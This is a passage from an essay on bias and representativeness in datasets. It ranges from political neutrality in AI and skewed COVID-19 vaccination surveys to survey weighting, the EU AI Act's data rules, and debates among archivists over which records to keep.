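The contractors were making a practical point about what they control. Fisher, Appel and colleagues go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), arguing that no developer could deliver complete neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They reason that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, that silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and that even a commitment to neutrality endorses particular values, such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, since people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers. And because a model's answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still be slanted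 in a given conversation.

These arguments are not equally convincing. A referee who applies the rules evenly will often see the stronger team win, and few people would call that referee biased. So silence that helps the stronger side violates neutrality only if neutrality requires equal effects rather than equal treatment. The argument from the values behind neutrality is better, since someone who rejects tolerance can fairly complain that a tolerant chatbot has taken sides, though most developers can accept that complaint.

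Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the thought that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

- For a single answer, a model can refuse, sidestep the question, set out all the reasonable views, or label its answer as slanted.
- For a whole system, developers can give every user much the same answers, match the system's leanings to each user's, or disclose its leanings.
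- Across all the systems in use, society can rely on a variety of models with different leanings.

Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing to answer may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, the user may take that figure as a recommendation. Presenting all the reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make weak ones seem more credible than they are.

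The eight techniques seem to approximate different standards of neutrality rather than a single ideal, much as 500 and 870 are different standards for the nurses. A system that gives everyone the same answers can't also match its leanings to each user's, except where the users already agree. A government that wants a neutral model has to pick one standard, and a contractor can't tell which from the word "unbiased" in a contract.

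### Some datasets are still worse than others

Bias is a matter of degree once someone sets a standard. If the standard is the make-up of the nursing profession, and 87% of nurses are women, a set of 1,000 photographs of nurses with 850 women is off by 20 and a set with 300 women is off by 570. Both sets are biased, but a buyer who wants an accurate picture of the profession should choose the first, so the claim that all datasets are biased doesn't justify using the second.

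Disagreement about the standard doesn't always matter either. A set with 950 women is further than one with 870 from the profession's share (by 80 instead of 0), from the ideal of 700 (by 250 instead of 170) and from the population's share (by 450 instead of 370). People who hold any of the three standards can therefore agree that the set with 950 is worse. They can also agree that a set with 300 women is worse than one with 500. Between 500 and 870, a company can reduce its bias by one standard only by increasing it by another, so it has to say which standard it cares about. Outside that range, moving the number closer to the range reduces bias by all three standards.

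## When does an unrepresentative dataset lead to errors or harm?

A company can reasonably choose among several proportions of women for its nurse photographs. But when people use a dataset to measure a fact, such as how many adults have had a vaccine, there is one right answer, and a skewed dataset can miss it by a long way, however big it is. Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a good example, because researchers could check them against something close to the truth.

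### Three surveys of vaccination

In early 2021, three teams were regularly asking American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers with the doses that state and local offices had reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

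| Survey | Answers per round | Recruitment | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | invitations in Facebook users' news feeds | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | a standing panel, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

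Pollsters publish a margin of error to show how far chance could have moved an estimate. The CDC's figure fell inside the Axios-Ipsos margin in 10 of 11 rounds. Delphi-Facebook, the largest survey, had margins too narrow to see on a chart, and the CDC's figure was far outside them. Readers who trusted that survey would have been very confident in a wrong estimate.

Bradley and colleagues also calculated how many people a perfectly random survey would have needed to be as accurate as each of these. For Delphi-Facebook in April 2021, the answer was fewer than 10. By May, a random survey less than 1% the size of the Census Household Pulse would have matched its accuracy. Errors like these could have done real damage in a state near herd immunity, which estimates at the time put at 70 to 80% of the population. Bradley and colleagues note that a 10-point mistake there could be the difference between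 containment and uncontrolled spread.

The Delphi-Facebook team had warned that the survey was for comparing places and times, and that readers should treat any single figure with caution. This defence only partly succeeds, because the survey exaggerated the growth in vaccination as well as its level. In March its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), although by May the correlation had risen to 0.78. The CDC's count may also have been wrong, but if about 60% of adults had had a dose, a 10% error in the count would explain only six points of the 17-point gap.

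Most of the difference seems to have come from recruitment. Delphi-Facebook reached active Facebook users and did not adjust its results for education or race. People with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its adjusted sample, compared with 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated than college graduates. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. One March round included only 21 of these people, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted that round by age and gender alone, its estimate was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time.

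Small surveys can be wrong too. Of three other small or medium online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of adults under 60 in Germany with a vaccination benchmark, and 29 differed from it by more than chance would explain. The median error was 9.8 percentage points.

### Why size didn't help

Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician who worked on the vaccine study, had already explained the problem with a short formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that when someone uses the average of a sample to estimate the average of a population,

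error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where N is the number of people in the population and n the number in the sample.

The first term, ρ (rho), is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. If vaccinated people are slightly more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire, ρ is slightly above zero and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if they are slightly less willing. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 for 255 million American adults.

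The second term measures how much of the population is missing. It is zero if everyone is in the sample, and large if the sample is a small fraction of the population. The third, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which measures how much people's answers differ. If everybody would give the same answer, σ is zero and one interview is enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split.

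The formula is another way of writing the difference between the two averages, so it holds exactly however people got into the sample, provided their recorded answers are true.

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 presidential election. Using a large election survey, he estimated that ρ for saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation. For a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, the second term is √99, or 9.95, and σ is about 0.5, so the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = −0.025, an underestimate of 2.5 percentage points. For this question, the 2.3 million answers are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, which has a typical error of 0.5/√400, also 0.025.

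The formula also shows why collecting more of the same data reduces error so slowly. With ρ unchanged, Delphi-Facebook would have needed four times as many answers, a million a week, to halve its error, and would still have been 8 or 9 points out. Size becomes a large advantage only when the sample covers most of the population. Statisticians had asked a practical version of Meng's question, whether to trust a small random survey or an administrative database covering 80% of the population. With a ρ of 0.05, such a database would be as accurate as a random sample of 1,600 people, and with a ρ of 0.005, as accurate as one of 160,000.

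Since ρ depends on the answer as well as on the people, the same dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, as Meng points out. Facebook users might be a good sample for estimating how many adults are left-handed. But Bradley and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't assume this without evidence, since an error in one answer shows that the sample is not representative.

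Developers run the same risk when they test a program. Suppose a skin-cancer program correctly diagnoses 95% of men and 75% of women, and the developers test it on photographs of which 95% come from men. They will measure its accuracy as 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 75% = 94%. In a clinic where 55% of patients are women, its accuracy would be 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 75% = 84%. The test overstates the program's accuracy in the clinic by ten percentage points because it includes so few women. Doubling the number of photographs in the same proportions would only make the developers more confident in the 94% figure.

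### When weighting can repair the skew

If the makers of a dataset know how it is skewed, they can often correct the skew by weighting. Suppose half of a country's voters live in cities and half in the countryside. A pollster interviews 900 urban voters, of whom 60% support a new law, and 100 rural voters, of whom 30% do. That is 540 + 30 = 570 supporters out of 1,000, so the raw estimate is 57%. Weighting the two groups equally gives (60% + 30%) / 2 = 45%, so the raw poll would have predicted the wrong result in a referendum.

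To correct for this, the pollster divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Urban answers get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and rural answers get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each rural answer therefore counts nine times as much as an urban one.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 100 people. Survey statisticians measure the loss by calculating an effective sample size, n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 2.78, so CV² is 1.78 and the effective sample size is 1,000/2.78 = 360. The margin of error grows from about 3 points either way to about 5, which is worth accepting to remove an error of 12 points.

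A skewed sample does little harm when the groups hardly differ on the question, and weighting it can increase the error. If 58% of rural people supported the law, the raw estimate would be 59.8% and the true figure 59%. Leaving the skew uncorrected would give a typical error of about 1.7 points, counting both bias and chance, while weighting would raise it to 2.6.

Developers can weight training examples in the same way. If 950 of 1,000 photographs show men and the developers want the sexes to count equally, each photograph of a woman has to count 19 times as much as one of a man. The formula gives an effective size of 190. That figure measures the precision of an average, so it doesn't show exactly how much a model will learn, but it suggests why weighting is a poor substitute for more photographs of women.

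Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If all 1,000 interviews took place in cities, the pollster has no rural answers to weight and must either assume that rural people think like urban ones or interview rural people too.

Weighting also fails when the people who respond differ from others in their own group. Suppose the poll is online and the rural people who answer it are mostly those with fast internet connections. Of these respondents, 45% support the law, compared with 30% of all rural people. The weighted estimate is now (60% + 45%) / 2 = 52.5%, which again wrongly shows a majority in favor. This failure is dangerous because the weighted sample is exactly half rural, so checking its proportions reveals nothing wrong. Something like this probably happened to the Census Household Pulse. The Census Bureau weighted its answers by education, race, age and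 sex, and the estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence played a part, but the survey didn't record people's politics because census agencies aren't allowed to ask.

### The Xbox polls

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes a daily poll run on Microsoft's Xbox gaming network in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of the 345,858 respondents, 93% were men, compared with 47% of the electorate, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19%. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

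In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots, mostly from its own subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones. It predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Landon carried only two states.

But when they first took part, the Xbox players had each given their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political outlook and vote in 2008. Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells, one for every combination of these. Many cells had few players or none, so the researchers could not simply average the answers within each. They instead fitted a statistical model that estimated each cell's support for Barack Obama partly from similar cells. The estimate for older Hispanic women in Ohio, for example, drew partly on the answers of other women, other Ohioans and other Hispanic voters. The researchers then averaged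 the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the 2008 electorate, which they took from exit polls.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. The average error across the states was 2.5 points. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use games consoles, was within a point of the exit poll. Some estimates were weaker, such as the one for white moderates, which differed from the exit poll by 7 points.

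The lopsided Xbox sample worked where the Census Bureau's more careful one did not, for three reasons. Women were scarce on Xbox, but 7% of 345,858 people is still about 24,000 women. More importantly, the players had told Wang and colleagues their party and their previous vote, which probably account for most of the difference between a young male gamer's politics and anyone else's. The researchers could also find out how common each kind of voter was. If any of these had been missing, the correction would have been much worse. Even so, the researchers could not have known beforehand that the remaining self-selection was harmless. They could tell only from the election result, and most datasets are never checked in that way.

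Self-selection can also change from week to week. Most polls in 2012 showed big swings around the first presidential debate. According to *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, the mix of people who answered polls changed more than voters' intentions did. A newspaper that reported a collapse in a candidate's support may have been misled because the candidate's disheartened supporters had stopped answering polls.

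### Do scientists need representative samples?

Some epidemiologists think researchers worry far too much about representative samples outside polls and public health planning. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, argue that scientists want to know how nature works, which is a different task from describing a particular population. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters choose animals that are as alike as possible, rather than a typical cross-section, so that any difference between treated and untreated animals can be attributed to the treatment.

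Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, gives the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who studied the effects of smoking by following male British doctors. The doctors differed from most of the world's smokers in sex, class, nationality and much else, but scientists considered the findings widely applicable. Rothman adds that even researchers who want to know whether an effect differs between groups should avoid a representative sample. If 5% of a population is over 80, a representative study of 1,000 people will include only 50 people that old, while a study of the same size with equal numbers in five age bands will include 200 and give a much clearer comparison.

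The epidemiologist Mark Elwood largely agrees with Rothman and colleagues in *On representativeness* (2013), one of the replies the journal printed. He argues that researchers can still make valid comparisons among the volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, even though only about 5.5% of the people approached took part. But he adds that representativeness is critical when the purpose is to measure how common something is. Many studies are meant to do both, and their planners usually have to trade one against the other. Rothman and colleagues fairly claimed in their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), that the invited commentators were on their side.

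A serious weakness of this position is that volunteering can distort comparisons too. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 smokers have heart disease and 100 of every 1,000 non-smokers do, so smokers are twice as likely to have it. A study recruits a tenth of the non-smokers and a tenth of the healthy smokers, but only a twentieth of the smokers with heart disease, perhaps because they expect to be criticized for smoking. It ends up with 10 sick people among 90 smokers (11%) and 10 among 100 non-smokers (10%), so the difference almost disappears. An unrepresentative sample is safe for finding causes only if people's reasons for joining don't depend on the cause and the effect together, and researchers often can't tell whether they do.

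Problems can also arise when people apply the results elsewhere. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think that Rothman and colleagues conflate two aims, understanding how an effect varies with other factors and predicting how large it will be in a given population. An evenly spread sample is better for understanding. For prediction, the sample needs to match the population only in its mix of factors that change the effect. In a drug trial, the mix of eye colours doesn't matter if eye colour has no influence on the drug's effect.

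Sikorski and colleagues give the example of efavirenz, a fairly cheap HIV drug that American regulators approved in 1998 after tests in the United States. A genetic variant that slows the breakdown of the drug is much more common in Zimbabwe. The drug works in the same way in both countries, but more Zimbabweans are at risk of side effects at the American dose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of patients without the variant have side effects, and 40% of those with it do. If 4% of patients in one country have the variant, 6.4% of its patients will have side effects. If 20% have it in another country, 12% will. A trial in the first country would therefore underestimate the second country's rate by almost half. Sikorski and colleagues note that adjusting the dose may solve the problem, but doctors can do this only if somebody has noticed that the variant matters and found out who has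 it.

The skin-lesion models that did worse on photographs from Brazil are a similar case, but a hospital using one would have to look for a higher rate of missed cancers instead of a gene.

### What European law asks for

European lawmakers have also tied representativeness to use. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the people the system is meant to be used on, and the place and setting where it will be used. Providers must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to prevent them, and identify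 gaps in the data.

The article therefore doesn't forbid bias in general, or require every dataset to represent Europe as a whole. A provider could lawfully train a program intended only for children's hospitals on images of children alone. The same images would be a problem if the provider sold the program for patients of all ages.

The weak points are the words "sufficiently" and "intended". The Act sets no figure for how representative a dataset must be. The provider also states the system's purpose, so it can make its data look more representative by describing that purpose narrowly, though it may not then market the system for any wider use.

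An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, regulators cannot enforce Article 10, but it serves as a guide to good practice.

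### A test by use

Knowing how the data will be used helps in judging whether a skew is a fault. Most uses fall into four categories, each with a different check.

If inclusion in a dataset is correlated with the quantity being estimated, the skew is a defect unless the dataset's makers recorded the characteristics that explain it and know how common those characteristics are in the population. Wang and colleagues had both kinds of information, but the vaccine surveys lacked some of it. Collecting more data from the same source would not fix the skew.

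A dataset that mirrors the population may contain too few examples of some groups to serve everyone equally. If 2% of a clinic's patients have very dark skin, a perfectly representative set of 1,000 photographs contains only 20 of these patients, which is too few to teach a program much or to show how often it fails for them. Developers should deliberately collect more and report accuracy separately for each group, because overall accuracy can be high even when the program fails some patients.

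Researchers looking for causes can study male doctors or identical hamsters, provided that the comparison within the sample is fair. Errors can arise from how people came to join the study, or from assuming that an effect will be the same size in a population with a different mix of the factors that change it. Researchers should therefore record the factors likely to change the effect, as the makers of efavirenz would have had to do with the genetic variant.

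The useful check on a collection that preserves a subject, such as the Schlesinger Library's, is whether parts of that subject are missing. This check is enough only when people use the collection for that purpose. If someone uses the library's letters to estimate a figure for all American women, the library's good reasons for its choices won't make the estimate more accurate.

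## How did archivists come to defend deliberate selection?

The staff of the Schlesinger Library choose what to collect, and they publish their reasons. A century ago Hilary Jenkinson, the leading English writer on archives, thought that archivists should not choose. He feared that their opinions would get into the collection, much as critics of datasets worry about the opinions of the people who build them. Later archivists came to think they had to select, but they disagreed about what basis to use, and some still hold that judging records by their value damages the records.

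### Jenkinson's case against choosing

Jenkinson worked at the Public Record Office in London, which kept the British government's records, and published his *Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) notes that the First World War had produced roughly as many official records as the office already held. Somebody had to reduce them, and Jenkinson wanted to know who could do it without spoiling the records that remained.

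His answer depends on what he thought made archives useful as evidence. Suppose an official writes a memo about a widow's pension. He may be lazy or prejudiced, but he wants a decision on the pension and isn't thinking of historians a century later, so he has no reason to mislead them in particular. Jenkinson called this quality impartiality. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016) warns that the word doesn't mean that the records or their authors are trustworthy. A file full of prejudice can be excellent evidence of how the office treated widows. Jenkinson also counted the connections between papers, such as the memo and the application it answers, as part of the evidence.

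If an archivist keeps only the interesting pension files, a historian who reads them will learn which cases appealed to the archivist, and may mistake these for the office's usual work. Jenkinson thought historians would be no better at choosing, because they would favour their own research and couldn't foresee what later historians would ask. He therefore left the destruction of records to officials, who could throw away whatever their office no longer needed, provided they considered only its business and not its place in history. Under what he called the Golden Rule, they should keep enough for newcomers to carry on the work from the files if some accident wiped out the whole staff.

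Jenkinson expected an office to send its archive a compact and orderly set of files, as Tschan points out, though later archivists sometimes took him to want every scrap of paper kept. By the Second World War, practice had already departed from his scheme, even in his own country. *Reduction of Public Records*, a 1940 article, reports that officials in Norway, England, Poland and the Netherlands had to work with an archivist even in the first round of selection. Late in his career, Jenkinson conceded that selection for research was inevitable, but he still denied that it was the archivist's job.

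### Schellenberg makes selection the archivist's job

Theodore Schellenberg, of the National Archives in Washington, had much more paper to deal with. Between 1930 and 1952, according to Tschan, the American federal government created seven times as many records as in its whole previous history. Schellenberg thought that no government could afford to keep all its records, and that scholars would get lost in them if it did.

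In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, a National Archives bulletin, Schellenberg (1956) distinguished a record's primary value, to the agency that made it, from its secondary value, to anyone else who may use it later. Secondary value can be evidential, if the record shows how the agency worked, or informational, if it has information about the people, places and events the agency dealt with.

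When an agency lends money to farmers during a drought, the memos in which its directors set the lending rules have evidential value. The loan applications have informational value because they describe thousands of families' land, debts and animals, which a historian of farming could use even with no interest in the agency. Under Jenkinson's rule, the agency could destroy the applications once the farmers had repaid their loans, but Schellenberg's archivist could save them. Schellenberg wrote that archives value most of their modern public records more for this kind of information than for what they show about government.

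Schellenberg did not think his method was exact. He offered his standards as general principles that archivists should never regard as absolute or final. He saw an advantage in disagreement, since one archive would preserve what another discarded and the country would end up with fuller documentation. This is a good argument for having many selective collections, but only if the people who select have different interests. But Schellenberg also considered it an asset that archivists were generally trained as historians, and people with the same training may well discard the same things.

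Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection dangerous, and Schellenberg called Jenkinson an old fossil, but they agreed on a good deal. Schellenberg's *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* makes a point typical of Jenkinson, that public records lose much of their meaning when nobody knows which office or activity they came from. The two men differed over what archives are for. Jenkinson thought that archives exist because offices needed a record of their own business and that their use to historians is a lucky by-product, while Schellenberg thought that use was the reason to keep them.

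The fear of partial selectors continued after the quarrel, but people draw different conclusions from it. *Who Selects*, guidance from the International Association of Sound and Audiovisual Archives (IASA), quotes a warning that a historian's known involvement in selecting for an archive is "fatal to its impartiality". It concludes that archivists or librarians should select because outsiders have sectional interests, whereas Jenkinson would have excluded archivists too.

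### Ham's attack on passive collecting

In October 1974 F. Gerald Ham, the state archivist of Wisconsin, gave his presidential address, *The Archival Edge*, to the Society of American Archivists. He told his colleagues that their most important task was to select a "representative record of human experience", and that they were doing it badly.

He could draw on several critics. The historian Howard Zinn had complained in 1970 that American archives favoured government, business and the military and left the poor in obscurity. Gould Colman, an archivist at Cornell University, had pointed out that governments preserved documents out of proportion to their effect on culture, that the family was poorly documented, and that archivists collected whatever was easiest to get. Interviews could have filled some of the gaps, but they were expensive, so archivists mostly used them to record the parts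 of society that could pay and already had plenty of documents.

Ham blamed this partly on the belief that archivists are only custodians. He cited New York City's archivist, who told a reporter in 1969 that he tried to keep only what would help the city in a lawsuit, apart from the mayors' papers. Tschan thinks it unfair to present this as Jenkinson's theory, and following Jenkinson's Golden Rule would certainly have saved more. But an office concerned only with its own business has little reason to keep papers about people it has finished dealing with.

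Ham thought archivists who did select were not much better, and called them weathervanes because they followed whatever was in fashion among historians. Few cities, for example, had urban archives until historians rediscovered the importance of the city.

Ham wanted archivists to go out and look for records. His own institution had approached civil rights, student and anti-war groups in the 1960s before many of them dissolved, and he believed its collections on those movements would probably not exist otherwise. Archivists could also record interviews with ordinary people, take photographs and send questionnaires. For huge series of similar case files, they could borrow sampling methods from the social sciences. They could make room by being less reverent towards the papers of prominent people. Ham described one governor's papers that filled 1,500 cases, 1,200 of which could be freed by discarding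 duplicates and material of marginal worth.

Some of Ham's evidence was thin. He observed that none of the archival finding aids in one midwestern state mentioned brewing, although the state was famous for its beer, and joked that future researchers might conclude that nobody in Milwaukee knew how to make it. But finding aids are the guides that archivists write to their holdings, so the archives may have held brewery papers that nobody had described. His figures on new acquisitions are stronger evidence. Over thirty years, records of labour, protest and social welfare had risen from less than 1% of reported acquisitions to nearly a quarter, and Ham partly credited archivists who had worked to get them.

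Ham defended deliberate selection because he thought that the existing record was biased, that this was a fault, and that archivists could correct it only by planning what they collected.

### Booms, Samuels and Cook look for a standard

A representative record needs a standard for which parts of society matter and how much. Hans Booms, of the West German Federal Archives, had already addressed this problem in a 1971 speech to German archivists. *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage* (Booms, 1972) was partly a reply to an East German colleague who claimed that only socialism could settle which records were valuable. Booms found that the East German rules mostly ranked records by the seniority of the office that made them, as West German archivists had also proposed. The Marxist theory behind the rules made little difference. He also quoted an East German rule of thumb that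 archives would keep only about 1% of state records. When so little is kept, the choice of standard largely decides what later generations can know.

Booms thought archivists could not escape the values of their own society, and that it was hopeless to guess what future historians would want. He proposed that they judge records by the values of the time when the records were created. An archivist would study what people then had said in public about their own affairs, work out which events and developments had mattered to them, and look for the papers that documented these most fully in the least space.

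Booms wanted safeguards because the choice was subjective and nobody could reverse it. He proposed that a team draw up a written documentation plan covering five to twenty years and that, if possible, an advisory council with members from fields such as government, science, the media and business discuss it. The archivists would preserve the plan among the records and publish it if they could.

Using the values of the time would have protected the record from the archivist's prejudices but introduced those of the period. A society that thinks little of its domestic servants, for example, will seldom mention them in its newspapers, and a plan faithful to that society would leave them out. In practice, Tschan reports, Booms gave up studying public opinion as unworkable and turned to the institutions that a society sets up to carry out its wishes. The committees that reviewed his plans also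 disappointed him because, as Jenkinson had predicted, the historians on them favoured records that were useful for their own research.

Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others developed the documentation strategy, in which archives, the people who create records and the people who use them plan together how to document a subject or a region. For a town's steel industry, the company might keep its board minutes and the union its members' grievances, while a university interviewed the workers' families, so that no single archive would have to represent the whole industry. Samuels also argued that archivists should study what an institution does before deciding which of its papers to keep, and should create records themselves where important activities had left none. She dismissed Schellenberg's appeal to research use as subjective guesswork.

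In Canada, Terry Cook developed macro-appraisal, in which archivists first study the functions of government and how they affect citizens, and only then turn to the files. Suppose a department both hears immigration appeals and buys office furniture. An archivist who follows Cook would decide that the appeals matter and the furniture doesn't, and would never need to open the furniture files. This saves an enormous amount of reading, which is a large part of the method's attraction. But as Tschan points out, it only moves the judgement of value to a higher level. Terry Eastwood, another Canadian archivist, asked what a function was important in relation to, and Cook's method gives no neutral answer.

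### Duranti's objection

Luciana Duranti, an Italian archivist who taught in Vancouver, thought this development was a mistake. In *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory*, Duranti (1994) returned to Jenkinson's account of what archives are. If documents accumulate as by-products of an organisation's work, each has its place in the whole, and none is there because outsiders would find it interesting. Duranti argued that an archivist who ranks documents by value must judge their content. Even an archivist who claims to consider only who made them does this, because she prefers the records of an important office on the assumption that their content will be good.

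When an archivist destroys the low-ranked documents, she changes what the others mean. If she throws out a politician's dull letters, for example, the politician will seem to have dealt mainly with important matters. Duranti wanted archives to be evidence of the biases of the people who created the records, not of the archivists who looked after them.

Duranti allowed offices to reduce their files routinely, for example when a complete document replaces notes and sketches. She accepted that archives need defined jurisdictions and acquisition policies, and she held archivists responsible for what they fail to acquire, so she did not require them to keep everything or wait passively for records to arrive. But she ruled out judgements of worth that come from outside the records. She also ruled out documents made on purpose as evidence of what others said or did by word of mouth, because these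 are interpretation, and Ham's interviews would seem to fall under that ban.

Boles and Greene (1996), in *Et Tu Schellenberg?*, replied that the creators of modern records are not the innocent clerks Jenkinson imagined. Senior officials write with history in mind and purge papers that embarrass them. When the FBI proposed to destroy case files, scholars and others went to court, and in 1979 the dispute became a test of who should decide what to keep. The court told the National Archives to work with scholars on a plan to save files of historical as well as administrative value. In a later case about White House e-mail, a court held the Archivist of the United States in contempt for failing to protect messages he knew were about to disappear, though an appeals court overturned the order for technical reasons. Boles and Greene conclude that American law does not let government archivists leave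 the choice of what to keep to officials.

Boles and Greene also pointed out an inconsistency in Jenkinson's argument. He had suggested that archivists write regulations to guide the officials who destroyed files. Boles and Greene thought that telling someone what to throw away is effectively the same as throwing it away yourself.

The point about regulations is harder to answer than the point about dishonest officials, which only partly works because Jenkinson's impartiality never required officials to be honest. A file that an official has weeded to protect himself is still evidence about the office, if anyone can detect the weeding. But Jenkinson did need officials not to write for posterity. If presidents and college heads routinely do so, his guarantee of impartiality fails for the records that most people would want.

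The two sides disagree about a factual question, how much damage discarding does. Jenkinson had trained on medieval documents, where a single scrap might be the only trace of an event. Boles and Greene thought that modern offices document everything several times over, so weeding usually makes the connections between papers clearer. They admitted that there was no way to establish this from evidence.

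Duranti's argument is strongest within a single body of papers, such as the politician's letters, and weaker when an archive decides which bodies of papers to take. A policy of collecting from trade unions but not churches ranks the unions above the churches before anyone examines the papers. Duranti could answer that a jurisdiction only divides labour between archives and that another archive will collect from the churches, but this answer fails if none does.

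### A sample of society, or a sliver

Huang and Liem wrote that archives explicitly do not seek unbiased samples of the universe. This is true of the Schlesinger Library, but many archivists have wanted the profession as a whole to produce something close to an unbiased sample. Ham wanted archives to hold up a mirror to mankind. Booms thought the goal could only be to document the whole of public life, and Cook hoped for a comprehensive reflection of human experience. In 1984 the American archivist Faye Phillips, writing about collecting policies, reported that critics wanted archives to sample the records of the whole society. Even Duranti, who disagreed with most of them about method, wanted a society's archives to be complete in their meaning.

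The South African archivist Verne Harris gave reasons to doubt that anyone could achieve this. Writing in 2002 about the records of the apartheid state, he described what reaches researchers as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials destroy some records deliberately and lose others by accident, and archivists then keep only a fraction of the rest. Wars and fires also destroy records. According to Tschan, German bombs destroyed 60% of the First World War records that had prompted Jenkinson to write his manual.

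Suppose that officials have 100,000 dealings with citizens and write down 10,000 of them, and that half of those papers survive. An archivist who keeps 1% of the 5,000 surviving papers will have 50. If she chooses them at random, they will be a fair sample of the surviving papers. They will not be a fair sample of the 100,000 dealings if officials were less likely to write down the ones that went badly, or more likely to destroy the papers about them afterwards. She cannot correct for records that never reached her, just as a pollster with no rural answers cannot fill that gap by weighting.

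Ham's project is still worthwhile despite Harris's point. Archivists can add some of the missing dealings by interviewing citizens, and a record with some of their voices represents the whole society better than a record with none. But Harris's point does undermine the claim that any archive has become a mirror of society.

### The argument for choosing openly

Put together, the case for deliberate selection runs roughly as follows:

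1. Nobody can keep everything.
2. Nobody can undo the destruction of a record.
3. An archive that keeps whatever happens to reach it will favour the powerful, who produce more records and can better afford to preserve them.
4. Archivists can choose better than this default does.
5. Archivists should therefore choose deliberately, say by what standard, and keep a record of the choice.

No one in this debate denies that some records must be discarded. Digital storage is cheap, but somebody has to keep moving electronic records to new hardware and software, and Tschan reports that Cook and the American archivist David Bearman thought the cost prohibitive for archives. Jenkinson accepted the need to reduce the files but objected to archivists doing it.

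Archivists also agree that destroying records is final, but Booms concluded from this that they need an explicit plan for what to keep, while Jenkinson concluded that they should not select records themselves. Boles and Greene worried less than either, because they expected other records to contain the same information.

Jenkinson would probably have agreed that the default favours the powerful but denied that this is a defect. A government's files are supposed to show what the government did, and by that standard a collection that mostly concerns ministers may be unbiased. Zinn wanted a record of the lives of ordinary people, and by his standard the same collection is badly biased. Duranti took a position between the two. She wanted the records of a whole society to be complete, but opposed letting archivists improve the balance by judging the value of particular documents.

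The claim that archivists choose better than the default is the most open to doubt. Duranti denied it, at least for choices based on value. Ham himself described archivists who followed academic fashion, and Booms watched his historians favour their own subjects. The defenders of selection relied mainly on examples of what passive collecting had missed, but these don't show that planned collecting misses less. Ham saw the need for better evidence and urged university archivists to compare the records their institutions produced with the ones archives usually kept.

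Booms's advice to preserve the plan along with the records is useful whoever is right. It partly addresses Duranti's worry, because the plan lets later researchers study the selectors' biases as well as the officials'. A historian who finds no papers about brewing in Wisconsin could check whether archivists had searched for them, turned them down, or never considered the subject.

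## How does an archive's collection policy work?

A collection policy applies Booms's advice to everyday work. Archivists write down what they are looking for before anyone offers them papers, so donors and readers can check the archivists' choices against the policy. How much the policy limits those choices depends on how precise it is and who applies it.

### From an offer to a place on the shelf

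Staff at the Hoover archives told Jo and Gebru that committees write the mission statement and the collection policy. Curators then decide whether to accept a particular collection. Processors, who sort and index it, decide what to do with individual folders.

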